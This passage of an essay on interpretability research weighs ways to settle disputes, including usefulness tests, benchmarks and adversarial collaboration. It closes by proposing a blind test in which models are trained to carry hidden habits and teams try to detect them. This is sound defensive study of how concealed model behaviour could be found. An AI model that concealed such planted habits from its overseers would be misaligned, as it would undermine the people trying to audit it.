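At NeurIPS 2024 alone, 149 accepted papers mentioned at least one of these puzzles, but Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that the puzzles seldom matter in practice. Double descent usually disappears with standard methods for preventing overfitting, and grokking occurs mainly on small, artificial tasks. People can find a lottery ticket only by training the large network first, so finding one doesn't let them avoid that training. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, has said that he no longer thinks people should work on it.

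They want researchers to prefer explanations that also apply elsewhere over those that solve one puzzle in isolation, but they don't conclude that research on these puzzles is worthless. Work on grokking, for example, led one group to discover a numerical problem in softmax, a standard function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and to develop a more stable version. The clock algorithm also came from research on grokking. By their standard, knowing whether a small network uses the clock or the pizza is worth little unless it helps people understand other networks. The unifying account of McCracken and colleagues may be more useful, but only if it holds beyond the tasks those small networks perform.

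The main difficulty is that people have to judge usefulness before they do the research. Jeffares and van der Schaar concede that impact is hard to estimate, though they think researchers can do better than chance. But they also acknowledge that much of the practical value in their own examples came as a by-product of studying the puzzles, so a strict test of usefulness might have stopped that work before it produced anything. The same objection applies to Google DeepMind's decision to choose interpretability projects by their expected value for safety.

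Usefulness also depends on the user. A developer might want an explanation that makes training cheaper, while a safety researcher wants one that helps detect deception. Judging explanations by their usefulness would therefore bring back the disagreement over purposes that this test was supposed to settle. The test works better within a group that already shares a goal and has to choose between several true explanations.

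### Choosing a procedure

| Procedure | Words | Evidence | Purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published exchange | Good at exposing misread claims | Produces replications, but no agreed test | Can bring them into the open |
| More abstract description | Can show that two accounts are compatible | Only if it makes predictions of its own | Can't decide how much detail matters |
| Shared benchmark | Requires a definition for each score | Good for the methods and tasks it includes | Builds them into the choice of score |
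| Adversarial collaboration | Forces opponents to agree on measurements | Good if a test can give an answer soon | Seldom changes them |
| Usefulness test | Little help | Can't show which explanation is true | Helps only people who already share a goal |

Several of these procedures can separate disagreements over purposes from disagreements over evidence, though none can determine what people should care about. Mueller and colleagues did this by splitting faithfulness into two scores. Researchers could then ask which method was best for each goal instead of arguing about which circuit was more faithful.

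The order in which researchers use these methods also matters. Exchanging comments takes relatively little effort and may show that the two sides mean different things, which would make a joint experiment pointless. A benchmark built too early can lead researchers to keep using a poor definition. Opponents also need a measurement they both accept before they can design a decisive test. In the dispute over whether superposition causes adversarial examples, nobody yet has one that works on real image classifiers.

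The argument over sparse autoencoders is closer to a joint test. Both sides already agree that autoencoders do poorly when researchers know the concept and have examples of it. A neutral group could train several models to have hidden habits and give them to teams that don't know what to look for. Some teams would use autoencoders and the others only simpler tools, and all would have the same amount of time. Both sides would have to accept the models and the scoring in advance. The result would show whether autoencoders help people find planted habits, though habits that arise in ordinary training might be harder or easier to find.
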